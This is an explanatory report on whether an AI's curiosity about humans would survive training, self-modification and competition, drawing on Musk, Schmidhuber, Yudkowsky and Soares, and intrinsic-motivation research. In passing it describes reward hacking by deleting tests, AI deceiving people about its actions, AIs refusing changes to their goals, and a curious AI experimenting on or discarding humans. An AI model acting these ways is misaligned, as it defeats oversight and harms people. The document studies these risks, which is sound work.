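# Specifying AI values that persist: would curiosity or an interest in humans survive optimisation and competition?

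## The proposal that a curious AI would protect humans, and what could remove its curiosity

Value persistence is the question of whether an AI system's values will keep guiding its behaviour as developers train it and as it grows more capable, changes itself and competes with other systems. The question matters in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, because some hopes for a good future depend on the AI's own motives rather than on human control. One such hope is that a sufficiently curious AI would protect humans because it would find them interesting. Its most prominent supporter is Elon Musk, who founded xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar prediction some years earlier.

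### Musk's argument

Musk presented the idea in an online talk in July 2023, days after the announcement of xAI. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any person, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that humans are probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

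Musk also had reasons for preferring curiosity to moral rules, which Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes. One was that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Another was his worry that an AI with a good character might flip into the opposite character, an idea called the "Waluigi effect" after the counterpart of the video game character Luigi. The post found little evidence that such flips happen, and argued that if they did, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

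In February 2026 Musk gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a longer version of the argument, this time based on xAI's mission to understand the universe. He said that understanding requires a mind that exists and is curious, so an AI with this mission would want intelligence to spread, last and take many forms. It would also want to know where humanity will go, so Musk concluded that it would want humanity to continue.

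Patel objected that humans are unlikely to be the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, and that the robots would be copies of one another. He argued that the AI would also lose the information associated with humanity and never see how humans might have developed. This is a better argument than the comparison with asteroids, because it requires only that the AI expects to learn more by leaving humans alone than by using their resources for something else, not that humans are the most interesting thing in the universe. What the AI expects to learn depends on the alternative use, and thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, complains that Musk compares humans only with trivial alternatives.

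Musk does not expect humans to keep control of such systems. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume they would if silicon intelligence outweighs biological intelligence a million to one. Protecting people would then depend entirely on the AI's values. He said that "these things are only probabilities" and allowed that an AI might fail to follow its mission. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he repeated his core claim that the most important thing for AI safety is that the AI be truth-seeking and curious, and that such an AI will probably "foster humanity".

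The company's own documents emphasise scientific discovery and truth rather than curiosity about humans. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. An older company page, xAI's *Our Mission*, states the aim as speeding up human scientific discovery. SpaceXAI's newer *Understand the Universe* describes Grok as an assistant meant to "maximize truth and objectivity". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, defines truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". That definition does not mention curiosity about humans or any reason to keep them alive.

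Only curiosity supports Musk's argument, and it is easy to confuse with truth-seeking. A system could answer every question accurately without being inclined to investigate anything on its own. It could also know a great deal about people without wanting them to exist. Patel made the related point that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to be rigorous about physics, but their rigour did not make their governments safe. Musk replied that people stuck inside such a system will do their physics within it, which seems to concede that people can find the truth about nature while serving almost any purpose.

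By December 2026 Musk was also suggesting a different goal. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview with *Tablet* magazine's podcast, he proposed that AI could aim to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humanity. This goal refers to humans directly, so it doesn't rely on the argument that an AI interested in humans would protect them, but the AI would still have to keep the goal over time.

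### Schmidhuber's version

Schmidhuber helped invent long short-term memory, a type of neural network that companies used widely for speech recognition and translation. (A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units.) Since 1990 he has also worked on programs that invent their own experiments to find out how the world works, which he calls artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a design from that period with two networks, one that produces outputs and one that predicts their consequences. The predictor learns to reduce its errors, while the producer learns to find outputs that still cause errors, so the producer gains nothing by repeating outputs whose consequences the predictor can already predict.

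Schmidhuber also expects AIs' interest in humans to fade once they understand us. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he predicted that life will continue to fascinate some AIs, at least until they understand it completely, but that most will care more about the opportunities in space. In a December 2017 interview in The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins" until they understood life and civilisation, and would then be more interested in one another. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he compared this with people, saying that anybody loses interest in things he understands.

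Schmidhuber does not rely on lasting curiosity to keep humans safe. He is also optimistic because he expects AIs and humans to have little to fight over. He told *The Hindu* that space has about a billion times more sunlight than Earth receives, and that AIs would emigrate to where the resources are. He also argues that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them. However, he acknowledges that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. An AI that had finished studying humans could wipe them out in the same way, without any hostility.

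### What has to be true for the proposal to work

The proposal depends on three claims: that the AI will become curious, that its curiosity will favour humans who are alive and flourishing, and that this curiosity will last. Astral Codex Ten objects to the second claim, pointing out that scientists are curious about fruit flies but their curiosity is usually bad for the flies.

Because the protection fails if any link fails, its probability is the product of the links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

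P(protection through curiosity) = P(curious) × P(favours flourishing humans, if curious) × P(lasts, if both hold)

For illustration, someone who gives each link an 80% chance should give the whole chain about 51%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Humans might survive for some other reason, such as the distance that Schmidhuber expects, so a low figure does not imply that they will go extinct.

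Musk and Schmidhuber disagree about the last link, that the curiosity lasts. The proposal needs an AI to stay curious about humans, not just to stay curious in general. The AIs Schmidhuber describes stay curious for billions of years but direct almost all of that curiosity at other things. Musk thinks humans would remain worth watching because they keep developing. His position is strongest if an AI cannot work out in advance what humans will do, because it then has more to learn by watching them.

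### Goals, drives and selection

Whether a value lasts depends partly on what kind of value it is. A terminal goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, as a person might listen to music because they enjoy it. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues only because it helps with another goal, as a commuter catches a bus to get to work and stops catching it if the office moves next door. A drive is a built-in tendency to seek something, whether or not the system would endorse it on reflection, like a dieter's appetite for cake. Curiosity could be any of these, and observing that a system explores a great deal is not enough to tell which.

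Optimisation and selection pressure can both change an AI's values. Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. A satnav set to find the fastest route will send a driver past a rubbish tip to save a minute, because its measure doesn't include scenery. Selection pressure is any process that makes some traits or systems more common because of their effects. A trait of an AI model is a measurable property of its outputs or internal activity, such as flattery or exploration. If supermarkets buy only tomatoes that survive a long lorry journey, growers will plant more tough-skinned varieties, and flavour may decline even though no one wanted worse tomatoes.

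The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Greater intelligence makes a system better at achieving its goals, but does not by itself replace them with goals that humans would approve of.

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, connects this view with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In its account of Hume, people should change beliefs that do not fit the world, but desires cannot be corrected in this way. The essay contrasts this with a view it attributes to followers of Immanuel Kant, that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge as they learn more. A reader's comment below the essay disputes its account of both philosophers and gives the example of someone who wants a glass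 of gin but no longer wants to drink it after learning that the glass holds gasoline. In this report's terms, learning that fact removes an instrumental goal (drinking what is in that glass) but does not change the wish for gin.

The essay argues that the Kantian view is not necessarily more hopeful for humans. It imagines superintelligences that try to understand the universe, discover some cosmic purpose and give up their earlier inclinations to serve it. Humans might have no place in that purpose, and an AI built to be friendly could set them aside with regret. In this scenario, a curious AI's search for understanding would itself change its values. Developers have to give an AI an interest in humans if the orthogonality thesis is true, because intelligence will not supply one, but learning could remove that interest if the thesis is false.

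### Three processes that can remove a value

Training is the process that developers control most directly. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns a higher score, called reward, becomes more likely, so a trait becomes more common if outputs that show it score higher on average than outputs that do not. But the score depends on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that earns reward for every curious-seeming action, then uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. This AI passes every test of curiosity, but it might have learned to be curious only about things that already exist. It could then want to stop people having children, because new people would only make things more complicated.

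Patel raised a version of this problem with Musk, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error blows up whatever its designer claims. Patel replied that an AI can respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it has done. Curiosity is even harder to verify, because an experiment can show whether a discovery is real but not whether the system made it out of interest or for the reward.

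A system judges changes to itself by another standard, its current goals. An AI that can edit its own program or design its successor will use those goals to compare the futures it expects with and without a change. The Oxford University Press essay gives the usual reason why such an agent would refuse to alter its desires, which is that a future self with different desires would not pursue the present goals. This protects terminal goals, but not an instrumental goal that has stopped being useful or a drive that the system regards as a nuisance. It also protects mistakes. If training has produced the AI that is curious only about existing things, that AI will preserve the faulty version, because nothing is wrong with it by the AI's current goals.

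Competition selects among whole systems, not among the traits or goals inside one. If several kinds of AI are growing in number or resources at different rates, a kind's share of the total rises whenever it grows faster than the average, weighted by current shares. This happens even if no one intends it, and regardless of whether the successful systems have the values their makers wanted or the declining ones were content with theirs.

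Training reward, an AI's present goals and growth among rivals are different measures of a value, and a value can do well on one and badly on another. If an AI explores because exploring earned reward in training, and it later finds an easier way to get what it wants, it has no reason to keep the habit when it rewrites itself. An AI that wants to watch human civilisation develop as an end in itself would keep that wish through any number of rewrites. But the wish could be a handicap among rivals, because this AI leaves land and energy to humans that another system would use to build more copies of itself. An appetite for resources might help a system grow, but developers who noticed it in training would probably penalise it.

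Competition can also preserve an AI's curiosity without preserving its interest in humans. In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber argued that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as those that have it. If he is right, competition could favour curiosity, but it would be curiosity about whatever helps a system to grow. In the same talk, he predicted that self-driven AIs would go to outer space, where almost all the matter and energy is.

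Neither supporter of the proposal expects a single AI with no rivals, the case in which competition would matter little. Musk said in 2023 that a "unipolar" future, with one company monopolising AI, would be undesirable. Schmidhuber predicted in a 2017 essay that there would be many kinds of AI, with partly conflicting and quickly evolving goals, each trying to survive amid intense competition and collaboration. He expected some people to join them by uploading their minds into computers, but wrote that those minds would eventually have to "change beyond recognition" to keep up.

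## Decide whether the value is an end or only a means

The first question is whether an AI holds a value as an end (a terminal goal) or only as a means (an instrumental goal). This is hard to tell for curiosity, because investigating things is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still have to learn about metals, energy and the people who might switch it off, and its research could look just like that of an AI that values discovery for its own sake.

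### How a system can investigate without being curious

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of information by its effect on decisions. The value of information is the expected gain from better decisions that a piece of information would allow, before subtracting the cost of getting it. For a system that has to choose an action *a* and could first learn some fact *X*, the formula is:

VOI(X) = E[ max over *a* of E(U | a, X) ] − max over *a* of E(U | a)

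Here U measures how well things turn out by the system's own goals, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected U if the system learns X before choosing, and the second is the expected U if it chooses without knowing X. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. With an ordinary forecast, the best policy has an expected utility of 77. With perfect knowledge of the weather it would be 91, so that knowledge is worth 14, and a better forecast can't be worth more than that.

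The value of information is never negative, because a system can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the best action is the same whatever the system learns.

Suppose an AI notices an odd patch of dirt and thinks there is a 5% chance that something worth 100 lies underneath. It could keep whatever it found, so digging has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 100 = 5. If digging uses resources worth 3, the AI expects to gain 2 overall and digs. If digging uses resources worth 6, it expects to lose 1 and walks past. Now suppose another AI also values digging for its own sake at 4, whatever it finds. It expects to gain 6 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it digs both times. The two AIs behave differently only when digging uses resources worth more than the expected value of what they might find.

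The patch of dirt comes from *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They use it to present an objection to their own view. People sometimes investigate things for no good reason and find treasure, and it seems that no calculation would have led them to look. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can learn from such cases that certain kinds of information often prove useful in unforeseen ways. It could then make a policy of always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom, and of investigating discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. They add that human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. For example, students often find the mathematical explanation of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

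### Boredom and the exploration–exploitation trade-off

Boredom also pushes people to learn by making them tired of what they already know. The corresponding calculation weighs trying options of unknown value against repeating the best option found so far, which is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

A traveller's favourite restaurant is worth 6 to her each evening. She has never tried the one next door, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is worth 10 and an 80% chance that it is worth 4, for an average of 5.2. If she tries it tonight, she can expect to lose 0.8 this evening. But if it is better, she gains 4 on every later evening, so she can expect to gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for each evening she has left after tonight. With ten evenings left after tonight, she can expect to gain 7.2 overall. On her last evening she can only expect to lose 0.8, so she should go to her favourite.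 If she is bored enough to value novelty itself at more than 0.8, she will try the new place even then.

Yudkowsky described where this calculation leads in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. In his account, evolution gave people boredom because exploring was useful, but people now want to keep having new experiences for their own sake. An AI that wanted only paperclips would not. It would search hard for better methods at first, then less as the improvements got smaller, and would finally use the best known method repeatedly. One commenter objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years. That is a fair criticism of his account of humans, but it doesn't affect his account of the paperclip maker.

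Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a similar example, in which a superintelligence controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe once, until it expected almost no further improvement. Then it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that for ever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would have no reason to care. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a real AI to have such a simple goal. The example also assumes that the best recipe stays the best. In a changing world, a system might have to keep exploring indefinitely.

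If an AI's interest in humans is a means of this kind, it could end even sooner than Schmidhuber predicted. An AI that studies humans only to make better decisions would stop once learning more about them could no longer change what it does, which might happen while it still understood them poorly.

### The argument that a superintelligence would not be curious

Soares made the general argument in his essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity: an experience they enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution built into them, and a set of behaviours that help in working out how the world functions. An effective AI probably needs the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value discovery as an end. He makes the same point about survival. An AI that has to fetch coffee can see the need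 to avoid being hit by a truck without fearing death, because it can work out that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked.

Together with *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, the essay gives an argument in five steps:

1. An AI that achieves difficult goals has to investigate things it does not understand.
2. A system can investigate whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, without valuing investigation for its own sake.
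3. The need to investigate is therefore no evidence that the AI must value investigation as an end.
4. An AI that already investigates whenever this is worthwhile has no reason, by its current goals, to give itself a love of discovery.
5. A superintelligence will most likely investigate only as a means.

The first step is a claim about the world that few people would dispute. The digging example establishes the second in principle, and the third follows from it. The fourth also follows logically, provided that the AI judges changes to itself by its current goals. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with an AI that wants only titanium cubes. This AI can correctly predict that if it changed to seek happiness, it would be glad it had changed but would make fewer cubes, so it declines the change. They compare taking a pill for curiosity to taking one that makes people love opening car doors, which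 would not help anyone buy groceries.

The fifth step is a prediction. The earlier steps show that a capable AI could do without curiosity and that an AI without it would not add it, but they don't show whether training will instil it in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up using the pure calculation because it is the most efficient method and because AIs with many different starting points could arrive at it, including some that start out curious and replace the drive. They call this outcome only "most likely", and they allow that language models may acquire some instrumental strategies as ends, as humans did. They also say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They are more confident in the narrower claim that AIs will not care about curiosity in its specifically human form.

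Human evolution is the best evidence against being too confident in the fifth step. It favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, yet some people now study distant galaxies for pleasure. A process that rewards only results can therefore turn a means, such as curiosity, into an end.

### Why limited agents may need built-in drives

One commenter on Soares's essay accepted that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour but asked how it would become superintelligent in the first place. A system that is still learning cannot calculate the value of information well, and a drive to explore would let it improve through free play. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that computing the value of information exactly is "#P-complete" even for one of the simplest kinds of probability model, so nobody knows a method that always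 stays fast as the number of unknowns grows. Real systems therefore have to use shortcuts, and a built-in drive to explore is one that takes little computation.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether evolution would favour such drives. They separated the reward that an agent learns from during its life from its fitness, which in biology means reproductive success and which they measured by the food it ate. Then they searched for the reward function *r* that led to the highest average fitness across many environments:

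r* = the *r* that maximises E[ F(life history of an agent that learns from *r*) ]

Evolution would favour any reward function that makes the agent eat more over its life than it would if it were rewarded only for eating.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes, whose positions varied between environments. Closed boxes held food, which the agent could eat only in the single step after opening the box, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Of the 54,000 reward functions the team tried, the best made hunger less unpleasant when a box was opening. This made the agent play with the boxes while they were empty, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. Some other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but it then failed to take the time to eat.

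The second experiment gave a clearer result. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It could see the worm only when standing on it, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers allowed the reward function to include a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where *c* was the number of steps since it last took that action there. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the results were:

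| What the bird's reward depended on | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a large bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worst because of a flaw in how it learned. It assumed that what it could currently see was all the relevant information, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The exploration bonus kept other birds moving. In this report's terms the bonus is a drive, because the agent seeks it from birth rather than working out that exploring will bring food.

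### Whether the result extends to very capable systems

Some of the same researchers then let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*). The exploration bonus didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was always far enough to reach the worm. It did help birds in between, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have. The researchers conjectured that an agent with no limits would never benefit from a reward that differed from its designer's goal.

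They also repeated the experiment with the hidden worm and added an agent that remembered which corridors it had already checked. By remembering and planning, this agent ate about 0.115 worms per step. The bird with the bonus ate 0.075, roughly two thirds as much, using its drive alone. Both kept exploring for as long as they lived, because the food kept moving.

More curiosity does not always help limited agents either, because which drive is useful depends on the weakness it makes up for. In another of their experiments, the grid contained a dark room where the agent could not tell two positions apart. The best reward function gave a small bonus for actions that the agent had rarely tried, but a large penalty for going where its predictions were poor. With this penalty, the agent went around the room instead of through it and did almost as well as the best possible agent, while an agent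 rewarded only for eating kept going in and out of the same side.

A superintelligence would still have limits, because the world is far more complicated than a 3 × 3 grid and would contain other intelligent systems. It might therefore still benefit from a drive, but these experiments don't show that it would need one. The researchers had to put the advice "try something you haven't done lately" in the reward function because the agents could not understand advice or reason about their own weaknesses. A more capable system could adopt the same rule as a policy and drop it when it stopped working.

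AI systems also lack some of the limits that make curiosity useful to animals. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that a kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas a robot cat could start with everything earlier robot cats had learned. A large group of robots could also explore without any of them being curious, if each stubbornly acted on a different theory of the world and all of them learned from the ones that succeeded.

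Some direct evidence suggests that agents can learn to explore without being rewarded for it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines whose payouts stayed the same for a while and then changed. They rewarded it only for winning. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the payouts lasted 30 rounds on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploring and exploiting, scored 0.61. When they cut the model's memory to 32 tokens (the small units in which it reads its history), its score fell to about zero. They take this as evidence that exploration disappears when the agent cannot use what it learns.

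Their experiment does not fully answer how a system gets started. The researchers generated the training data by choosing actions at random, which provided the exploration, so the agent didn't have to be curious while it was learning. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that agents trained on total reward by leading methods can fail to learn to explore if exploring means giving up reward early on. Its remedy was to train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. This supports the view that developers may have to build exploration into training, but doing so does not require the finished system to value exploring.

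Language models that act as agents may still explore less than would help them do their tasks. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in the environments where such agents were working, and the agents regularly found these solutions but ignored them. Settings that made the agents more likely to use the solutions also gave the best results on the original tasks, so developers have a practical reason to encourage curious behaviour. That pressure would favour the behaviour whether the model valued discovery for its own sake or only for its results.

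Even if training or evolution creates a drive, the drive may not last once it stops being useful. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population of creatures in which each mother passed on her reward function, adjusted in the light of her own experience. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its members had originally found rewarding, although no one told the creatures to survive. Engineers can also improve an agent's reward function while the agent is running, using a method that Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. A drive that exists because it compensates for a weakness is therefore a doubtful basis for a permanent interest in anything, particularly humans, unless studying humans remains useful.

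### How to tell an end from a means

A test has to create a situation in which exploring has stopped being useful. These questions do so in different ways:

| Question | If exploring is only a means | If exploring is an end |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system still explore when it knows that the answer cannot change any decision? | No | Yes |
| Does it explore when the cost is greater than the likely benefit? | No | Yes, up to a point |
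| Does it explore when it has no time left to use what it learns? | No | Yes |
| Does it lose interest after exploring has brought no benefit for a long time? | Yes | No |
| Would it give up studying living people if records of them were just as useful? | Yes | Not if it values the living people themselves |

Psychologists have used similar tests on animals. Singh and colleagues describe findings that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to explore one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal if food stops following it, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal even when no food follows. These results led most psychologists to conclude that animals do not explore merely because exploring has brought them food in the past.

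An animal could pass all these tests because of a drive it would gladly lose, so testers also need to ask whether the system would keep the tendency if it could remove it.

The tests are also harder to run than they look in the table. Almost any fact might matter later, so a system that explores an apparently useless question may have noticed a use that the tester missed. It may also be following a generally sensible rule, such as always checking unfamiliar noises, in a case where the rule doesn't help. And a language model can claim to love discovery because its training rewarded that claim.

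Testers can partly get around these problems by raising the penalty for exploring and recording where the system stops. In the digging example, the AI that digs only for treasure stops when the penalty passes 5, and the AI that also likes digging stops when it passes 9. The difference of 4 is how much the second AI values digging itself. The equivalent test for an interest in humans would measure how much a system would give up to keep people alive and flourishing after they had nothing useful left to teach it.

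## Work out what the value asks for at its maximum

If an AI passes these tests and values discovery as an end, what this means for humans depends on exactly what it counts as discovery. A mildly curious child behaves well enough under almost any definition, because the child has little power to act on it. But a very capable AI could search for whatever scores highest by its definition, and the result might look nothing like the examples people had in mind when they called the AI curious.

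### Three definitions of curiosity

Researchers build curious programs by giving them an intrinsic reward, which depends on what the programs observe and learn rather than on success at a task. Three common definitions of this reward are prediction error, information gain and compression progress.

With prediction error, the program guesses what it will observe next and earns more the worse its guess turns out to be. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward for taking action *a* after observing *x* as:

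r = −log p(x′ | x, a)

Here x′ is a simplified form of what the program observes next, and p is the probability that it had given to that observation.

Information gain is the change in the program's beliefs about how the world works. If the program gave hypothesis θ a probability of p(θ) before it saw the data D, and gives it p(θ | D) afterwards, the reward is:

IG = sum over all θ of p(θ | D) × log[ p(θ | D) / p(θ) ]

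Compression progress is Schmidhuber's preferred definition. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes a program that stores everything it has ever observed and looks for patterns that let it store the same history in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is a pattern of this kind, because one short formula replaces a great many separate records of falling objects. The reward is the number of bits saved when the program replaces its old compression method with a new one:

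r = C(old method, h) − C(new method, h)

Here h is the history so far and C is the number of bits needed to store it.

Suppose the program knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with a 50% chance of each. The first toss gives 1 bit of prediction error and 1 bit of information gain, because the program could not predict the result and the result shows which kind of coin it is. Later tosses give neither. If the program instead knows that the coin is fair, every toss gives 1 bit of prediction error but no information gain, because the program learns nothing about the coin. Compression progress agrees with information gain here. A record of a thousand heads shrinks to a short instruction, while a record of a thousand fair tosses takes about a thousand bits however long the program studies it.

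| What the program watches | Prediction error | Information gain or compression progress |
|---|---|---|
| A dark room | None once it expects darkness | None once it expects darkness |
| Static on a TV | High for ever | None once it knows the static is random |
| A subject with patterns it can learn | High at first, then falls | High at first, then falls |
| The same subject once learned, if chance still plays a part | Stays above zero | None |

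### The noisy TV problem

An agent that maximises prediction error should prefer random noise to anything it can learn. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about a curious robot that cannot stop watching static.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in 2018. They had already found that agents rewarded only for curiosity, measured by prediction error, outscored random play in 70% to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the agents processed the images. In a maze of nine rooms, agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal nearly always learned to reach it, while agents rewarded only for reaching it never found it. When the researchers put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel, learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

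*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's early programs, which rewarded prediction error. In 1991 he proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead, but this takes a lot of computation, so later researchers also looked for remedies that need less.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), some of whom had built the maze, found a noisy TV in an ordinary video game, Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a prediction-error reward ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near the doorway the agent could never tell which room it would be in next. The researchers therefore gave the agent a prediction task in which chance played no part, which was to predict how a second neural network,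 with random but fixed settings, would respond to each image. The agent was rewarded for its errors, which were large for unfamiliar images and shrank as the images became familiar. With this reward added to the game's own points, agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for the original prediction-error reward and 4,753 for an average human.

This agent would ignore a TV that switched among a few pictures, but as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out, it could watch for ever if the TV never repeated a picture. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du returned to rewarding improvement and found a way to estimate it with less computation. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing new. When they added a source of random noise to a simulated driving task, their agent explored 12% less of the environment, while agents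 using six other methods explored 33% to 86% less.

Even when an agent has no difficulty learning, these definitions lead to different behaviour. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagined a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent can find out at the start whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a colourful display of random digits. They proved that an agent maximising prediction error always keeps the display rather than finding out. An agent maximising information gain finds out, provided that it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Under two similar measures of learning, an agent would rather learn three facts one at a time than four facts at once, because several small changes of belief add up to more than one large change.

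Engineers who use curiosity to train language models keep the reward for it small, a limit that the proposal to make an AI "maximally" curious would remove. For example, *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers to which it assigned a low probability, but caps this bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward.

### Interest ends when learning ends

Information gain and compression progress keep an agent away from the TV because the reward stops when the learning stops. But the reward would stop for the same reason with any other subject, including humans. Schmidhuber defines how interesting something is as the rate at which an observer is learning to describe it more briefly. He says that even a beautiful face becomes boring once the observer can find no more regularities in it.

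The total reward from a fixed set of records is therefore limited. Suppose an AI's records of humans take L₀ bits to store at first, then L₁, L₂ and so on as its understanding improves. After *n* improvements, its total reward is:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ

The middle terms cancel, leaving L₀ − Lₙ. Since Lₙ cannot fall below the length of the shortest possible description, the total cannot exceed L₀ minus that length. Once the AI reaches this limit, or cannot find a shorter description, the records have no further value to it.

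Information gain has a similar limit, because an agent cannot expect to remove more uncertainty than it started with. In the alarm example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and Viteri and colleagues show that its expected total gain is exactly 2 bits whichever strategy it follows.

An AI could also lose interest in humans without understanding them. Schmidhuber's agent loses interest in anything that seems likely to stay unpredictable, or that takes more effort to learn than other subjects. Such judgements can be wrong. For example, the digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, although a short program can generate them all. The argument that humans will stay interesting because nobody can predict them therefore works best if curiosity is defined as seeking prediction error, but that definition also makes static interesting.

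Humans keep having children, writing books and inventing things, so the AI would always have more to learn about them, and its interest need not fall to zero. But new facts alone aren't enough to sustain that interest, since static also produces new facts. The AI has to find new patterns in what humans do, and find them faster than it could by using the same resources for something else.

For example, suppose that studying humanity gives an AI 100 units of learning per year at first. Of these, 95 come from the existing backlog and halve every year, while the other 5 come from new things that humans do and continue indefinitely. The AI's best alternative use of the resources gives 10 units per year. After four years humanity still gives about 10.9 units, but after five it gives about 8.0, so the AI switches even though humans never stop producing new things to learn about, because they produce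 them too slowly.

### What a curious AI might do with people

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that a curious AI might find human suffering at least as interesting as human flourishing. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens.

None of the three formulas contains a term for how well anyone's life goes. A defender of the proposal could reply that free, healthy and educated people create more art, science and technology than prisoners do, so an AI that wanted novelty would want people to flourish. That is a reasonable answer to the tanks but a much weaker one to the control group, because the best way to learn what freedom does for people is to take it away from some of them and compare.

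Experiments with game-playing agents give a little evidence of how curious agents respond to danger. Agents trained by random network distillation often kept playing with dangerous objects after collecting all the points they knew how to get, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that these situations interested the agents because they had rarely survived long enough to see them. In the earlier study, purely curious agents did avoid dying, but only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. The evidence is indirect because these agents risked their own characters, not other people. But it does show that curiosity can lead an agent to preserve a life while death is boring, which is poor protection because death could become interesting.

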